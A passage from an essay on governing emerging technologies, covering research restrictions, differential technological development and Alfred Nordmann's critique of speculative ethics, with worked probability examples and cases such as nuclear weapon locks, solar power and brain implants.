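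A restriction can also let less careful people take the lead. Thierer and O'Sullivan warned that companies would move to countries with looser rules. The history of embryonic stem cell research partly supports them. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but Sandberg reports that private funding continued, some states paid for the research to keep it from moving abroad, and the field carried on worldwide.

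In the worked example, with a loss of 1,000, a restriction that prevented only 20% of the harm because the work moved elsewhere would cost 60, compared with 50 for doing nothing. The restriction would have to prevent more than 40% of the harm to be worth imposing. It could increase the harm if those who took the lead were careless enough.

Anthropic used the same argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument holds only if a rival is close behind, less careful, and unlikely to slow down too. Governments can sometimes hold rivals back. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the United States has pressed it since 2018 to restrict sales to China. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks a competitor could eventually copy the machines but might need well over a decade.

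### Developing the protection first

Policymakers can also change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in 2002. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

Bostrom doubted that any ban could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if people could develop it without rare materials or large factories. But even if a dangerous technology is bound to arrive, people can still influence which technologies arrive before it. Suppose it will appear in year 10 and a defence in year 15, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of disaster, or about 10% over the five years. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years,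 the chance falls to about 4%. Also delaying the dangerous technology by two years would close the gap.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments, charities and companies that fund research. Sandberg, who was one of the authors, divides the protective technologies into three kinds:

- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, American engineers began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.
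- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does.
- **Substitutes** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The electronic locks show why engineers should build safety in early. Many officers resented them, and Sandberg reports that the military may have set the codes to a string of zeros.

Solar power shows how much policy can speed up a substitute. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, a panel costs about 11% of its original price (0.8¹⁰). Governments that subsidised early panels were therefore also paying to make later ones cheaper.

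Funding protective technology is politically easier than imposing a ban because not everyone has to agree. If each of ten funders has an independent 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 89%. Researchers also tend to welcome new money more than new prohibitions. Sandberg's clearest example of a protective technology is encryption that resists quantum computers, which does little to help an attacker.

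Few technologies are so easy to classify. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield. A country that felt safe behind one might be more willing to attack first, and its rivals might strike before the shield was ready, even though a shield sounds purely defensive. Deliberately altering the climate, known as geoengineering, might limit global warming or disrupt the monsoon that India's farmers depend on. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who gives it only to his own side.

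Opinions about which technologies are protective can change quickly. In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, partly because it could help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now classify it as protective, although he thinks using it to develop defences might prove essential. He also points out that Bostrom counted surveillance as protective, while many people see it as a tool of tyranny.

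Nielsen also criticises the strategy on democratic grounds. It assumes that the remedy for technology's dangers is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can leave most people better off even if it doesn't stop the most determined violators.

Sandberg's conditions for success are a sensible guide. The protective technology should act directly on the problem, people should be able to tell whether it works, and extra money should be able to speed up its development. Screening orders for synthetic DNA meets these conditions fairly well, because it targets a specific step that an attacker may need. A general-purpose technology such as AI meets them poorly, because people will use it for both attack and defence.

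### Nordmann's objection

Funders who want protection early have to take seriously some technologies that do not exist. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). He noticed that writers on nanotechnology often began a sentence with a cautious "if", for example about machines that might one day read thoughts. By the end of the sentence, they were treating the consequences as an urgent problem, without any new evidence that the machines were on their way.

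One of Nordmann's examples was a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words using brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. According to the workshop's draft minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann saw no reason to expect this, because spelling through concentrated effort is very different from transmitting thoughts.

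The forecast turned out better than Nordmann expected. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed patients produce roughly 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. But his distinction was still a good one, because the implants decode attempts to speak, not private thoughts, and the mind-reading machines that worried ethicists have not arrived.

Nordmann also argued that people have only a limited amount of ethical concern and should not waste it on incredible futures. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave an example of what they thought ethicists were neglecting. Doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain with electrodes, which could also change a patient's mood or even personality. Ethicists had given this treatment much less attention than mind-reading.

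People usually defend speculation by arguing that preparing for something that never happens is a smaller loss than being unprepared for a disaster. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what the people doing the preparation could have done instead. In the worked example, with a loss of 1,000, analysing first is the best choice only if the analysis costs less than 8.4. Its true cost could easily be higher than that if it takes scarce experts away from more valuable work.

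A similar but more serious objection to the example is that somebody has to choose the 5% chance and the size of the loss, and anyone can justify a restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Nordmann criticised arguments that demand action on a possibility merely because nobody has ruled it out. He contrasted them with the case for acting on global warming, where people first looked for evidence that the trend was real.

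Exploratory engineering partly escapes this criticism because it begins with evidence about whether a technology could work. Drexler used calculations to try to show that his machines would work, rather than only describing what would happen if they did. But Nordmann also distinguished what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. Exploratory engineers study what the laws of nature allow, so they make the error he described if they treat a sound design as a forecast.

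In a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann argued that people can prepare for surprises without predicting the future. Firefighters, for example, train for a plane hitting a nuclear power station because planes crash and buildings burn. He also thought it paternalistic to judge future technologies by present values, since the people who live with those technologies will have their own values.

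His advice suits reactors and boilers, where past accidents give people a good idea of what to prepare for. It is less helpful for mirror bacteria, which have no accident record and might be impossible to contain after the first mistake. The charge of paternalism is also weak there, because people killed in a pandemic would have no chance to judge for themselves.
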